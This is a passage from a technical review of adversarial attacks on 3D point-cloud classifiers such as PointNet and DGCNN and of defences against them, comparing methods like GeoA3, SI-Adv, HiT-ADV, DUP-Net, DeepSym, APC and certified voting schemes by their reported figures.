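Here $n_p$ is the surface's unit normal at $p$. On a flat surface every neighbour lies at right angles to the normal, so $\kappa$ is 0. If the attack pulls $p$ out into a long spike, all its neighbours lie almost straight below it and $\kappa$ approaches 1. The attack compares each altered point's value with that of the nearest original point and minimises

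$$L_{\mathrm{cls}}(P') + \beta \big( D_C + 0.1\, D_H + D_\kappa \big)$$

where $L_{\mathrm{cls}}$ is the cross-entropy loss for the class the attacker wants, $D_\kappa$ is the average squared difference in curvature, and $D_C$ and $D_H$ are the Chamfer and Hausdorff distances. Nothing is fixed. Every point may move in any direction, and the penalties only make some moves expensive.

Wen and colleagues repeated Xiang and colleagues' test, and GeoA3 made PointNet output the chosen class every time. They scored roughness at the worst point in each cloud, as the average distance of its neighbours from the tangent plane there. GeoA3 scored 0.097, compared with 0.177 for Xiang and colleagues' attack. Removing GeoA3's curvature term raised roughness only to 0.106, whereas removing its Hausdorff term raised it to 0.159.

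SI-Adv replaces the penalties with a rule about direction. Huang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Shape-invariant 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, estimate the tangent plane at each point from its neighbours and let the point slide only within that plane. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss at point $i$, the attack uses

$$g_i^{\parallel} = g_i - (g_i \cdot n_i)\, n_i, \qquad s_i = \|g_i^{\parallel}\|_2$$

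The first formula removes the part of the gradient that would lift the point off the surface. The length of what remains, $s_i$, is the point's sensitivity, or how fast the loss changes as the point moves along the surface. The white-box version takes 50 small steps, re-estimates the planes after each, and changes no coordinate by more than 0.16. It fooled PointNet on 99.8% of ModelNet40 objects and DGCNN on 99.9%. The average Chamfer distance on PointNet was 0.000215, about a third lower than for Xiang and colleagues' attack in the same comparison.

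Sliding a point along the tangent plane of a curved surface still moves it slightly off the surface. On a chair leg with a radius of 0.1, a point that slides 0.03 around the leg this way ends about 0.004 outside it. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the method works poorly at edges and corners, where the estimated normals are also unreliable, and recommend smaller steps. It is also unclear how much the change of coordinates matters. *Eidos* (2024), which presents a later attack that optimises several measures of imperceptibility, tested SI-Adv's transformation and found that it added little.

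If an attack only slides points along a surface, the object's shape stays the same, and sampling the surface again should undo the attack. Wen and colleagues raised this objection to earlier work. A second version of GeoA3 does the opposite of SI-Adv by keeping only the part of each shift that points along the normal, so the surface itself bulges or sinks. When they rebuilt a solid surface from each altered cloud and sampled it again, the attack still produced its target class for 19.7% of objects on PointNet, 11.2% on PointNet++ and 8.2% on DGCNN, so most of the effect had depended on exact point positions. They 3D-printed 15 of the objects whose attacks survived resampling and scanned the prints, and 11 still fooled PointNet.

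HiT-ADV also deforms the surface, but it makes neighbouring points move together. Lou, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Hide in Thicket*, start from the intuition that people know a tabletop should be flat but have no firm idea of how the leaves of a plant should lie. The attack therefore looks for places where the surface is already complicated. It gives each point two scores, one for how much it matters to the classifier and one for how much the curvature varies around it, and adds them. After dividing the cloud into regions, it takes the best point in each and keeps the highest-scoring of these as centres $c_i$. Each centre gets a shift $\delta_i$ and a width $\sigma_i$, and every point in the cloud moves by a weighted average of the shifts:

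$$p'_j = p_j + \frac{\sum_i w_{ij}\, \delta_i}{\sum_i w_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\|c_i - p_j\|_2^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right)$$

The optimiser adjusts the shifts and widths but not the choice of centres. Its penalties favour small shifts, a small Chamfer distance, and wide, gentle bumps except in complicated areas. Each point's shift is an average of the centres' shifts, so no point can move independently. Points far from every centre also move, by roughly as much as the nearest centre.

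HiT-ADV succeeded on every ModelNet40 object against both PointNet and DGCNN. Lou and colleagues judged how natural the altered shapes looked mainly by how much the variation in curvature around each point had changed. On PointNet, HiT-ADV scored 0.47 and the best of nine other attacks scored 0.95, where lower is better. This measure favors HiT-ADV, which uses the same quantity to choose where to hide its changes.

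### Changing an object's topology

Topology describes properties of a shape that survive bending and stretching, such as the numbers of separate parts, loops and enclosed cavities. Counting these in a point cloud requires deciding which points belong together. Persistent homology, a standard technique, links points that lie within a certain distance of each other and gradually increases that distance. A ring of points closes into a loop at one distance and fills in at a larger one, and the gap between the two is the loop's lifetime. A mug's handle produces a long-lived loop, while accidents of sampling produce brief ones.

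Topo-ADV uses these lifetimes as something to attack. Nampoothiry, Venkatapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Topo-ADV*, suspected that classifiers rely on topology without having been designed to, and minimise

$$10\, L_{\mathrm{cls}} + 0.001\, L_{\mathrm{top}} + 5\, L_{\mathrm{geom}}$$

The topological term first shortens the 50 longest lifetimes of each kind and later lengthens them. Another part of this term, as printed, penalises the change in topology that it is meant to encourage, which looks like a sign error. The geometric term discourages changes in position, surface direction and curvature, as well as uneven shifts between neighbouring points. After every step, the attack projects the shifts onto the original tangent planes, much as SI-Adv does, and limits each point's shift to 0.55.

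The attack fooled PointNet on 99.86% of ModelNet40 objects and DGCNN on all of them, but the topological term contributed little to this. On PointNet, the attack succeeded 99.19% of the time with the classification loss alone and 99.09% with the topological term added. The altered clouds differed in topology, mostly in their cavities, but any attack that moves points will change some lifetimes, so this does not show that the classifiers had relied on those lifetimes.

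Topo-ADV's clearest advantage is how evenly it spaces points. On this measure, where lower is better, it scored 0.012 on PointNet and HiT-ADV scored 0.288. The figures for the older attacks exactly match those in Lou and colleagues' 2024 table, so they probably come from that paper. Some of the 24-fold gap may therefore come from the two groups computing the score differently. On change in curvature, Topo-ADV scored 1.23 on PointNet and 2.85 on DGCNN, much worse than HiT-ADV on both models.

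### Attacks that carry over to other models

Early attacks could also fail almost completely against models they were not designed to fool. In *Generating Unrestricted 3D Adversarial Point Clouds*, Dai, Li and colleagues (2021) ran Xiang and colleagues' attack against PointNet on chairs and other objects from ShapeNet, a collection of computer-drawn 3D shapes. The attack fooled PointNet on every chair, but only 2.2% of the altered clouds fooled PointNet++ and 1.3% fooled DGCNN. LG-GAN, an attack that trains a network to turn clean clouds into adversarial ones, fooled PointNet on fewer chairs (77.6%) but did much better on PointNet++ (31.8%) and DGCNN (27.6%).

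An attack that exploits quirks of one network's weights has no reason to work on another network. Two well-known methods try to avoid such quirks by demanding that the attack survive a clean-up. In outline, both minimise

$$(1-\gamma)\, f(P') + \gamma\, f\big(T(P')\big)$$

where $f$ is the misclassification loss, $T$ is the clean-up, and $\gamma$ sets how much weight the cleaned version gets.

AdvPC (Hamdi et al., 2020) uses an autoencoder as $T$, which compresses a point cloud into a short code and rebuilds the cloud from that code. An autoencoder trained on ordinary objects tends to lose details that those objects don't have. A change that remains after rebuilding has altered something more general about the shape, so another classifier is more likely to respond to it.

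AOF, by Binbin Liu, Jinlai Zhang and Jihong Zhu in 2022, uses a filter instead. It links each point to its neighbours and treats the coordinates as signals that vary across this network. The filter keeps the slow variation, which gives the overall shape, and removes the fast variation, which gives the small differences between neighbouring points. This is based on the theory that all classifiers depend on overall shape but differ in their sensitivity to fine detail.

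Both methods still fool the source model almost every time. In white-box tests, AdvPC fooled PointNet 99.8% of the time and DGCNN 98.8% (Huang and colleagues), while AOF fooled them 100% and 97.1% of the time (Lou and colleagues). But the altered shapes look less natural. AdvPC's Chamfer distance on PointNet was five times that of Xiang and colleagues' attack, and AOF changed curvature on PointNet more than any of the nine other attacks that Lou and colleagues tested.

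The trade-off between low distance scores and transfer may be hard to avoid. In *PWAVEP*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that an attacker who wants low distance scores should use changes that vary quickly across the surface, because shifts that alternate between neighbouring points largely cancel out, whereas a slow bulge moves a whole region. AOF uses slowly varying changes to make the attack transfer. *Imperceptible Transfer Attack and Defense on 3D Point Cloud Classification* (2021) tries to achieve both low distance scores and transfer. It moves points only along their normals, so that neighbouring points move together, and trains the attack against a small network that learns to distort the cloud.

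### Attacking through queries

If the attacker can submit clouds and see the scores for every class, the attack does not have to transfer by itself. Huang and colleagues used SI-Adv's sensitivities to build what they describe as the first query-based black-box attack on point-cloud classifiers. Its attacker has a substitute model and works as follows:

1. Compute the sensitivity and best sliding direction of every point on the substitute, and rank the points.
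2. Take the most sensitive point, slide it a fixed distance in its best direction, and query the target.
3. Keep the move if the score of the correct class fell. Otherwise try the opposite direction, and leave the point alone if that fails too.
4. Go on to the next point until the target's answer changes.

The attack works because different classifiers are sensitive to mostly the same points. Huang and colleagues compared the 30% of points to which PointNet, PointNet++, DGCNN and the more recent CurveNet were each most sensitive. On average, two models shared 75.8% of these points, compared with the 30% expected by chance.

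With DGCNN as the substitute, the attack fooled PointNet on 99.9% of objects after an average of 30 queries, CurveNet on 99.9% after 82, and PointNet++ on 95.8% after 417. SimBA, an image attack that tries coordinates in random order, needed an average of 115 queries for CurveNet and 684 for PointNet++, with similar success rates. Using the much simpler PointNet as the substitute raised the average for CurveNet only from 82 to 87 queries.

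These figures come from steps of 0.32, which is very far to move a single point in a cloud scaled to fit a unit cube. At that distance, the tangent plane is usually no longer close to the surface, so some of the stray points reappear. Smaller steps look better but take more queries. The attack also needs the model's scores, so it wouldn't work on a system that reports only a label.

### Shapes with no original

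All these attacks start from a real object. Dai and colleagues instead trained a generative adversarial network, AdvGCGAN, to produce adversarial shapes from random numbers and a label such as "chair". Its generator makes the shapes, and its discriminator learns to tell them from real ones and to recognise their labels. Once the generator makes passable shapes, a second stage of training adds a loss that falls when the target classifier mislabels them.

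With no original, there is no distance to limit, so Dai and colleagues changed the definition. If $o(x)$ is the true label of a shape and $f(x)$ the classifier's answer, an ordinary adversarial example is an altered version of a shape that the classifier had labelled correctly. An unrestricted one is any member of

$$A_u = \{\, x : f(x) \neq o(x) \,\}$$

Read literally, this includes every mistake a classifier makes. Only the second stage of training makes the errors intentional, but PointNet++ misclassified about 99.9% of the generated shapes before the generator had been trained to fool it. Dai and colleagues suspect that PointNet++ relies too much on local detail, which the generator gets slightly wrong. That is a weakness in PointNet++, but it is a failure on unfamiliar data, so the near-perfect success rates on PointNet++ don't show how well the attack works.

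The trained generator fooled PointNet with 94.3% of its chairs. Shapes made to fool PointNet also fooled DGCNN 60.5% of the time, but those made to fool DGCNN fooled PointNet only 2.1% of the time. The 60.5% is hard to interpret without knowing how often DGCNN mislabels the generator's ordinary shapes.

The harder problem is establishing the true label, $o(x)$, of a shape generated from scratch. A chair with slightly displaced points is still a chair, but a generated shape has no original to guarantee its label. AdvGCGAN relies instead on the part of its discriminator that recognises labels. A "success" therefore means that two networks disagree, and the target may be right. Dai and colleagues checked quality with statistics that compare the generated shapes with real ones as a group. After training against PointNet, coverage for chairs, roughly the share of real chairs that are the closest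 match to some generated chair, fell from 15% to 3%. The generated chairs had become much less varied, and the statistics cannot show whether each one still looks like a chair.

A new shape can therefore count as an adversarial example if someone built it to cause the error and people agree on what it is. Checking the second condition requires human judges.

### What "imperceptible" has meant

Wen and colleagues showed 128 online participants pictures of an original cloud, the version altered by GeoA3 and the version altered by Xiang and colleagues' attack, and asked which altered version looked more like the original. Participants chose GeoA3 in 82% of 1,500 trials. This is good evidence that GeoA3 preserves a cloud's appearance better than the older attack. Participants didn't have to say whether a cloud had been altered, so the result doesn't show that people fail to notice the changes.

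Huang, Lou, Nampoothiry and their colleagues compared attacks by computed scores. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) did the same in *Rethinking Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks on Point Cloud Classification*, testing eight earlier attacks and two of their own. SubAttack, the better-looking of their two, moves points with large gradients in larger steps. It also splits the cloud at random into four parts and, at every step, tries all 15 combinations of parts and moves the combination with the best balance of damage and distortion.

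The table compares five attacks on PointNet using ModelNet40. All five succeeded on every object in Chen and colleagues' runs. Lower values are better in every column. The last column comes from Lou and colleagues, who did not test SubAttack.

| Attack | Chamfer (× 10⁻⁴) | Hausdorff (× 10⁻²) | L2 | Seconds per object | Change in curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiang and colleagues | 4.60 | 3.75 | 0.77 | 93.6 | 0.95 |
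| GeoA3 | 6.55 | 0.56 | 1.36 | 97.2 | 1.71 |
| SI-Adv | 3.72 | 2.57 | 0.56 | 1.0 | 1.46 |
| HiT-ADV | 44.67 | 3.97 | 1.42 | 35.4 | 0.47 |
| SubAttack | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.16 | 1.0 | – |

The scores conflict. HiT-ADV has the smallest change in curvature but by far the largest Chamfer distance. Lou and colleagues describe its deformations as natural enough to escape notice, but Chen and colleagues call them visible, based on their own examples. SubAttack does very well on Chamfer, Hausdorff and L2 distance, but those are the distances it minimises when choosing which parts to move.

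People preferred GeoA3 to Xiang and colleagues' attack by more than four to one, yet the first two rows show that GeoA3 has worse Chamfer and L2 distances and a greater change in curvature. Only the Hausdorff distance, which depends on the single point that strays farthest, ranks the two attacks as people did. The attack settings differed between papers, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a few stray points bother people more than slight roughness everywhere, and that an average over all points can hide what they notice.

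## Defences for point-cloud classifiers

Early results suggested that point clouds are easier to defend than photographs. Liu and colleagues tried three simple defences for PointNet on 16 hand-picked classes of ModelNet40: training the network on one-step attacks, deleting outliers before classification, and deleting the 100 points with the largest gradients.

Many later defences still begin with a version of the outlier filter. It computes $d_i$, the average distance from point $i$ to its $k$ nearest neighbours, and deletes the point if

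$$d_i > \mu + \alpha\sigma$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of these averages over the whole cloud. Liu and colleagues set $k$ to 10 and $\alpha$ to 1. Suppose $\mu$ is 0.05 and $\sigma$ is 0.01, so the threshold is 0.06. The filter deletes a point 0.3 off the object. But if a point rises only 0.02 from a flat patch, neighbours that were 0.05 away are now 0.054 away, so the filter keeps it.

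The table shows the share of correctly classified objects that each attack caused PointNet to misclassify. The first row shows how much each defence reduces accuracy when there is no attack.

| Attack | No defence | Adversarial training | Outliers deleted | High-gradient points deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 0.5% | 2.6% | 0.7% |
| Scaled by whole cloud, one step | 39.8% | 7.3% | 4.6% | 10.2% |
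| Scaled by whole cloud, ten steps | 74.2% | 37.1% | 16.2% | 19.9% |
| The same, clipped | 45.2% | 32.6% | 10.9% | 14.2% |
| Scaled point by point, ten steps | 64.5% | 59.1% | 19.7% | 32.2% |
| One point at a time | 40.9% | 9.0% | 0.5% | 8.0% |

Liu and colleagues attributed the filters' success to both the data and the network. Clean points are spaced fairly evenly along a surface, so displaced ones stand out, and a defender can delete some points without destroying the shape. Max pooling also keeps gradient attacks from moving many of the points, so once the filter has removed the altered points, the untouched ones can supply the maximums. Liu and colleagues concluded that point clouds are inherently easier to defend than images, and proposed that future attacks should at least be able to defeat the outlier filter.

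However, they report no attack that took either filter into account, and an attacker who knows the threshold can stay below it. The adversarial training was also weak because it used one-step attacks. Training on such attacks had already failed to protect image classifiers against iterated ones, and here it barely helped against the ten-step attack that moves every point equally far.

A defence can look about three times as strong if the tester computes the attacks on a model other than the defended one. Ten-step attacks computed on the adversarially trained PointNet fooled it 37.1% of the time. In the study's transfer tests, only 11.7% of the attacks that had succeeded on an ordinary PointNet also fooled the adversarially trained one.

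### Attacks computed through the defence

DUP-Net, which Hang Zhou and colleagues presented in 2019, adds an upsampling step after the outlier filter. It deletes outliers (with $k$ at 2 and $\alpha$ at 1.1), then passes the remaining points to PU-Net, a network trained to fill in sparse clouds, which returns 2,048 points. The filter is meant to delete points the attacker displaced, and the upsampling is meant to put the remaining points back on a natural surface.

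Sun and colleagues attacked the whole chain. Gradients pass through PU-Net because it is an ordinary differentiable network. The filter has no usable gradient, since it either keeps a point or deletes it, so they treated it as a mask. At each step, the attack runs the real filter and computes the gradient for the surviving points as if the filter were absent. This closely follows the method Athalye and colleagues had used against image defences that clean their input.

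DUP-Net with PointNet as its classifier was 86.3% accurate on clean clouds. The attack in the original DUP-Net evaluation, which was computed on PointNet alone, lowered accuracy to 84.5%. An attack computed through DUP-Net's upsampling network, PU-Net, but not its filter lowered accuracy to 74.7%, and one computed through both lowered it to 0.0%. Without the filter, PU-Net and PointNet also fell to 0.0% under an attack computed through both networks, so upsampling alone offered no protection.

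The successful attack needed larger changes, with an average L2 distance of 1.62 for the whole cloud instead of 0.77. Sun and colleagues judged the results almost indistinguishable to the eye, though they ran no test with human viewers. They also found that the extra distance was largely unnecessary. Projected gradient descent reduced DUP-Net's accuracy to 5.4% without moving any coordinate by more than 0.01, in clouds whose coordinates ran from −1 to 1. Such small shifts create few outliers for the filter to remove, and PU-Net was sensitive to them.

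GvG-PointNet++, introduced by Xiaoyi Dong and colleagues in 2020, adds a check to PointNet++. For each neighbourhood of points it summarises, the network also produces a gather vector that should end at the centre of the whole object. If the vector misses the centre by more than a set distance, the network discards that neighbourhood's features. Training minimises the usual classification loss $L_{\mathrm{cls}}$ together with a loss $L_{\mathrm{gather}}$ that measures how far the vectors miss.

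The original evaluation used an attack that followed only the classification loss. Wherever the network discards a neighbourhood, the gradient of that loss stops, so the attack lost much of its guidance. Sun and colleagues instead maximised

$$L_{\mathrm{cls}} - \beta L_{\mathrm{gather}}$$

which pushes the network towards a wrong answer while keeping the arrows on target, so that the altered neighbourhoods pass the check. They also tried the reverse, an attack that ignores the classification and only drives the arrows off target. The network then throws away so many neighbourhoods that the rest are not enough to identify the object.

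With an L2 limit of 0.16 on the whole cloud, accuracy fell to 16.9% under the original attack, 4.4% under the combined loss, and 4.1% under the attack on the arrows alone. When every coordinate could move by up to 0.05, the figures were 5.4%, 2.2% and 0.0%. The attack on the arrows does better under the second limit because each point has its own allowance, so the attacker can disturb many arrows at once. In this case the safety check gave the attacker another way to make the network fail.

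### Pooling and adversarial training

Sun and colleagues then tried adversarial training, the defence that had best withstood attacks on image classifiers. They trained PointNet on seven-step attacks that could move each coordinate by up to 0.05, and tested it with 200-step attacks computed on the trained network itself, under the same limit. The standard version, with max pooling, classified 80.5% of clean clouds correctly but only 16.1% of attacked ones.

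They suspected the pooling step and replaced it with a range of alternatives.

| Pooling in PointNet | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 80.5% | 16.1% |
| Sum | 76.3% | 25.1% |
| Median | 84.6% | 7.5% |
| Attention (PMA) | 73.9% | 25.4% |
| FSPool | 82.8% | 29.8% |
| SoftPool | 79.8% | 30.1% |
| DeepSym | 82.7% | 33.6% |

The median did worst, which is surprising because statisticians use it for its resistance to outliers. If five points have the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 9 for some feature, raising the 9 to 100 changes the maximum and the sum but leaves the median at 3. Sun and colleagues found that this resistance mainly slows the attack down. Projected gradient descent needed many more steps to raise the loss against median pooling. The seven steps available during training produced only weak attacks, so the network learned little from them and remained vulnerable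 to the 200-step attack used in testing.

In max pooling, each feature sends its gradient back to only one of the 1,024 points during training, so the network learns nothing from the other points' values for that feature. Sum pooling spreads the gradient evenly, so the network learns more from the attacks, but it gives altered points the same weight as the rest and loses accuracy on clean shapes. Attention pooling learns a weight for each point. It did about as well as sum pooling, probably because its simpler versions apply the same weight to all of a point's features.

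FSPool, SoftPool and DeepSym rely on sorting. If the network sorts the 1,024 values of a feature from largest to smallest, the result is the same whatever order the points came in, and the layers that follow can treat each rank differently. DeepSym, which Sun and colleagues designed, first applies one more linear layer to the point features $F$, because the preceding step sets about half of them to zero and makes the sorting unstable. It then computes

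$$g_j = \mathrm{MLP}\big(\mathrm{sort}(F'_{:,j})\big)$$

where $F'_{:,j}$ is the list of values of feature $j$ after the extra layer, and MLP is a small five-layer network shared by all the features. A single layer with weight 1 on the first rank and 0 on the rest would reproduce max pooling, and equal weights would reproduce the sum. DeepSym can learn anything in between, and its gradient reaches many points at once.

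DeepSym reached its best result on ModelNet40, 47.0% adversarial accuracy, when trained with twenty-step attacks. In the same setting, max pooling reached about 18.5% and SoftPool about 40.5%. DeepSym reached only the 33.6% in the table when trained with seven-step attacks, which take less compute, so its best score is partly due to the harder training as well as the pooling. DeepSym raised the number of trainable parameters in PointNet from 0.8 to 1.4 million and the running time from 2.2 to 3.1 milliseconds. It helped less in DeepSets, a simpler network for unordered sets, where adversarial accuracy rose from 21.8% to 26.9%.

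These results are more credible than most in this field because the attacks targeted the trained network, and attacks with full access did more damage than those that used only its outputs, as is normal when a defence does not hide its gradients. The results also give no sign that point clouds are easier to defend than images, which makes the early optimism hard to maintain. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had kept 45.8% accuracy under attack, although a limit on colour values is not comparable to a limit on coordinates. DeepSym was also trained only on shifted points, so its scores are weak evidence of how well it resists added or deleted ones.

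### Rebuilding the surface

Other researchers kept trying to clean the input, with better tools than an upsampler. *APC* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes IF-Defense, a 2020 method that reconstructs the object's surface with an implicit function. This is a network that estimates whether any given position in space lies inside or outside the object, and the surface is the boundary between the two. IF-Defense infers such a function from the suspect cloud, then shifts the points by repeated optimisation to restore that surface.

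In one comparison, PointNet averaged 80.6% accuracy over eleven attacks on ModelNet40 when defended by IF-Defense, and 72.3% when defended by DUP-Net. IF-Defense was slow, at 3.2 seconds per object. It also failed on ScanObjectNN, a set of real indoor scans, where accuracy under attack averaged 42.2%. Most of this loss came from the defence itself, which cut accuracy on clean scans from 80.4% to 43.3%. IF-Defense tries to restore complete surfaces, which may well distort real scans because they have holes and noise.

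PointDP, which Jiachen Sun and colleagues proposed in 2022, uses a diffusion model. Such a model learns to turn noise into plausible shapes by removing a little noise at a time. The defence adds enough random noise to the suspect cloud to mask the attacker's small shifts, then uses the model to remove both. The right amount of noise is hard to choose because too little leaves the attack in place, while too much erases the features that distinguish one object from another.

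In *3D-ANC*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the PointDP defence with five noising and five denoising steps. With this defence, PointNet's accuracy was 72.2% against GeoA3, which roughens the surface slightly, and 51.9% against HiT-ADV, which bends whole regions. A few steps of noise hide fine roughness better than they undo a smooth bulge.

Ada3Diff tries to add the right amount of noise to each point cloud by estimating how distorted the cloud is. Li and colleagues had no official code, so they wrote their own version, and found its performance erratic. With PointNet on ModelNet40, it kept 82.2% accuracy against the attack from *Eidos* but 51.1% against SI-Adv. They suspect that Ada3Diff underestimates the distortion from attacks designed to look undistorted, and therefore adds too little noise.

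Neither comparison includes an attack computed through the diffusion model, so the scores are probably upper limits. *Generating Adversarial Point Clouds Using Diffusion Model* (2025) instead uses a diffusion model to attack classifiers, generating added points without access to the target's weights, with success rates of about 90%.

### Cleaning methods from 2026

Jung and colleagues' own defence, APC, is a small network that predicts a corrective shift for every point from the point's nearest neighbours and a summary of the whole shape. APC adds this shift to the point's coordinates. They trained the network on pairs of clean and attacked clouds. The loss is lower when the corrected cloud is classified correctly, its points lie close to the clean ones, and its features match those of the clean cloud. APC has 0.2 million parameters and takes 0.002 seconds per object.

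Versions of APC trained on only one kind of attack kept 86.2% accuracy on ModelNet40 against that attack, but averaged 74.8% against the others. This agrees with the proposal in Ji, Wang and colleagues' 2023 benchmark, *Benchmarking and Analyzing Robust Point Cloud Recognition*, to train classifiers on several kinds of attack together. Jung and colleagues adopted this approach, using one attack that shifts points while keeping neighbours close, one that bends the surface, and one that deletes points. PointNet with APC then averaged 84.7% over the eleven attacks, close to its 86.6% on clean clouds.

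All of those attacks targeted the undefended classifier. Two results in the same comparison show that such tests are weak evidence of robustness. DUP-Net scored 84.8% against Xiang and colleagues' shifting attack, nearly the same as in 2019, although Sun and colleagues had since reduced its score to 0.0%. A PointNet with ordinary adversarial training scored 85.8% against projected gradient descent and 85.9% on clean clouds, but a similar model fell to 16.1% when Sun and colleagues computed the attack on the adversarially trained network.

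An attacker can also compute gradients through APC, a differentiable network that adds a shift to each point, just as through PU-Net. The outlier filter that Jung and colleagues run first is the same kind that Sun and colleagues bypassed with a mask. Nobody can say how far accuracy would fall until that attack is run on APC, but it has already overcome the same kinds of components in DUP-Net.

One advantage of APC is that a defender can train it for one classifier and use it with another. A version trained with PointNet averaged 83.1% on PointNet++ and 81.5% on DGCNN. Versions trained with PointNet++ or DGCNN transferred less well to PointNet, where they averaged 77.2%, below the 80.6% of IF-Defense.

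Li and colleagues' method, PWAVEP, needs no training at all. It starts from their argument that an attacker who wants small distance scores will use changes that alternate quickly from one point to the next. The defence works in four steps:

1. Connect each point to its 20 nearest neighbours and split the coordinates into coarse and fine variation with a wavelet transform, which records where on the object each piece of variation occurs.
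2. Score every point by how strongly the classifier's loss depends on its fine variation, and by how unusual the spacing around it is. The true label is unknown, so the loss uses the classifier's own prediction.
3. For the points ranked just below the top 1%, down to the top 10%, set the most suspicious component of the fine variation to zero and rebuild the cloud.
4. Delete the top 1%, which is about ten points in a cloud of 1,024.

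PWAVEP lowered accuracy on clean clouds by about one percentage point. On ModelNet40, PointNet with PWAVEP kept 75.5% accuracy against SI-Adv and 80.2% against GeoA3. A much cruder filter, which removes all fast variation from the whole cloud, came close in many tests and did slightly better on DGCNN against both attacks. Removing fast variation therefore seems to matter more than PWAVEP's elaborate scoring.

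The attacker in these tests knew the classifier but not the filter. PWAVEP's theory suggests that an attacker could evade it by bending the surface gradually and accepting a larger distance score. HiT-ADV already does something similar, and PWAVEP did worst against it in seven of the eight combinations of classifier and dataset that Li and colleagues tested. With PointNet on ModelNet40, for instance, accuracy was 66.5%. They did not include AOF, which deliberately concentrates its changes in slow variation across the surface, among the five attacks they tried. An attacker might also target the scoring step, because it depends on gradients that the altered points influence.

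### Retrained classifiers from 2025 and 2026

3D-ANC changes how the classifier arranges its classes. Networks represent each object as a list of features and choose the class whose weight vector fits that list best. Huang and colleagues observed that the features of different classes overlap heavily in PointNet, even for clean objects, so a small push can carry an object across a boundary. They replace the final layer with vectors spread as far apart as possible, so that for $K$ classes the cosine of the angle between any two is

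$$-\frac{1}{K-1}$$

Three classes would be 120 degrees apart. The 40 classes of ModelNet40 are each about 91.5 degrees from every other.

A fixed arrangement slightly lowered PointNet's accuracy on clean data, and Huang and colleagues note that ModelNet40 has about 900 chairs but fewer than a tenth as many bowls. They therefore let training rotate the whole arrangement without changing its angles. A second loss pulls each object's features towards its class average and pushes them away from the nearest other class, which matters for similar classes such as desks and tables. The method needs no attacks during training and filters out outliers before classification.

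Across five attacks on ModelNet40, DGCNN's average accuracy rose from 27.2% to 80.9%, and PointNet's from 39.5% to 78.8%. Huang and colleagues report no attack designed around the new layer or the filter. Accuracy varied widely by attack. The retrained DGCNN kept 84.3% accuracy against an iterated gradient attack, but 31.9% against GeoA3 and 28.4% against SI-Adv. PointDP did better against GeoA3, at 61.4%. The variation between attacks could have several causes. The attacks differ in how far they move the points, and the unusual final layer may give some of them a poor gradient to follow. An adaptive test would have to rule out the poor gradient.

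In *Multimodal Robust Prompt Distillation for 3D Point Cloud Models*, Gu, Lu and colleagues (2025) start from a classifier that compares a cloud's features with those of written class names. They leave that network unchanged and train only a few extra input vectors, called prompts. Training adjusts the prompts so that the features match those from three other networks: one that takes depth images of the object, one that encodes the class names, and a stronger point-cloud model. The loss leaves out any of these three networks on objects where the correct class is not among that network's top predictions. The depth images help because small shifts in three dimensions often disappear when the object is drawn in two.

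Training the prompts on clean clouds and clouds altered by projected gradient descent gave an average accuracy of 72.6% over eight attacks on ModelNet40, compared with 65.9% for adversarial training and 21.1% for the original network. The original network is a poor baseline because it classified only 71.0% of clean objects correctly, which the prompts raised to 90.5%. Some of the gain over it must therefore come from simply learning the task.

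Gu and colleagues describe the main attacks as white-box but report none tailored to the defence. Transfer attacks computed on PointNet++ did more damage, reducing the defended network's average accuracy to 65.7%, compared with 72.6% under the white-box attacks. Under AdvPC, its accuracy was 26.4% with transferred attacks and 40.0% with white-box ones. White-box attacks did more damage to the original network, as is normal, with accuracy at 21.1% compared with 46.9% under transferred attacks. The reversal in the defended network is one of the symptoms of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues identify. It doesn't prove masking here, but it suggests that the white-box attacks were far from the strongest possible.

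Alonso, Li and Li (2026), in *Beyond Defenses*, blame a mismatch between the object's surface and the network's features, in which a harmless change such as sampling the surface a little differently can move the features a long way. Their method, MAPR, gives the network extra information about each point, including an estimate of curvature and a description of its surroundings at several scales. It also adds a loss based on two versions of the same cloud, the original $X$ and a copy $X'$ with a small random rotation and some noise:

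$$L_{\mathrm{cons}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{D\big(f(X), f(X')\big)}{\|\Phi(X) - \Phi(X')\|^2 + \epsilon}\right]$$

$D$ measures how much the network's outputs differ, and $\Phi$ is the extra geometric information. The loss is largest when the output changes a lot but the geometry hardly changes.

MAPR raised average accuracy under attack by 20.0 percentage points on ModelNet40 and 8.8 on ScanObjectNN, compared with undefended versions of five networks. ScanObjectNN contains real scans, so the smaller gain is probably the better guide to practice. Random noise in training barely helped Goodfellow and colleagues' digit classifier, so MAPR's geometric features may be responsible for much of the improvement. These features also complicate the evaluation, because computing them involves choosing each point's nearest neighbours, a step with no gradient. An attack that treats the features as fixed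 would not account for part of its effect on the network.

### Certified defences

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the classifier's answer, so the guarantee doesn't depend on how hard testers tried to break it. The best-known proofs for point clouds assume a limit on the number of points the attacker may alter, and they rely on voting.

*PointGuard* (2021) draws many random subsets of the cloud, classifies each one, and returns the most common answer. An attacker who alters a few points affects only the subsets that include at least one of them. If 10 of 1,024 points are altered, a random subset of 16 misses all of them about 85% of the time. The attack can therefore shift at most about 15% of the votes from the leading class to the runner-up, so the answer cannot change if the leading class is ahead by 30 percentage points.

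PointGuard has to estimate these shares by sampling, so its guarantee holds only with high probability. Jung and colleagues estimate that methods that average over many altered copies of an object need 100 to 10,000 runs of the classifier per object.

*PointCert* (2023) offers a deterministic guarantee by splitting the cloud into groups that share no points. Each group contributes one vote. A point's group must depend only on its own coordinates, for instance through a fixed formula that converts them into a group number, so that adding a point leaves all the others in their groups.

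Suppose 250 groups vote for "chair" and 100 for "table". An added or deleted point changes one group, and the worst it can do is turn a vote for "chair" into a vote for "table", which shrinks the lead by two. After 74 such changes the vote stands at 176 to 174, and the answer is still "chair". One more change would produce a tie. In general, if the leading class has $v_1$ votes and the runner-up $v_2$, the answer survives any

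$$t = \left\lfloor \frac{v_1 - v_2 - 1}{2} \right\rfloor$$

additions or deletions. Moving a point amounts to deleting it in one place and adding it in another, which can affect two groups, so the same vote survives only 37 moved points.

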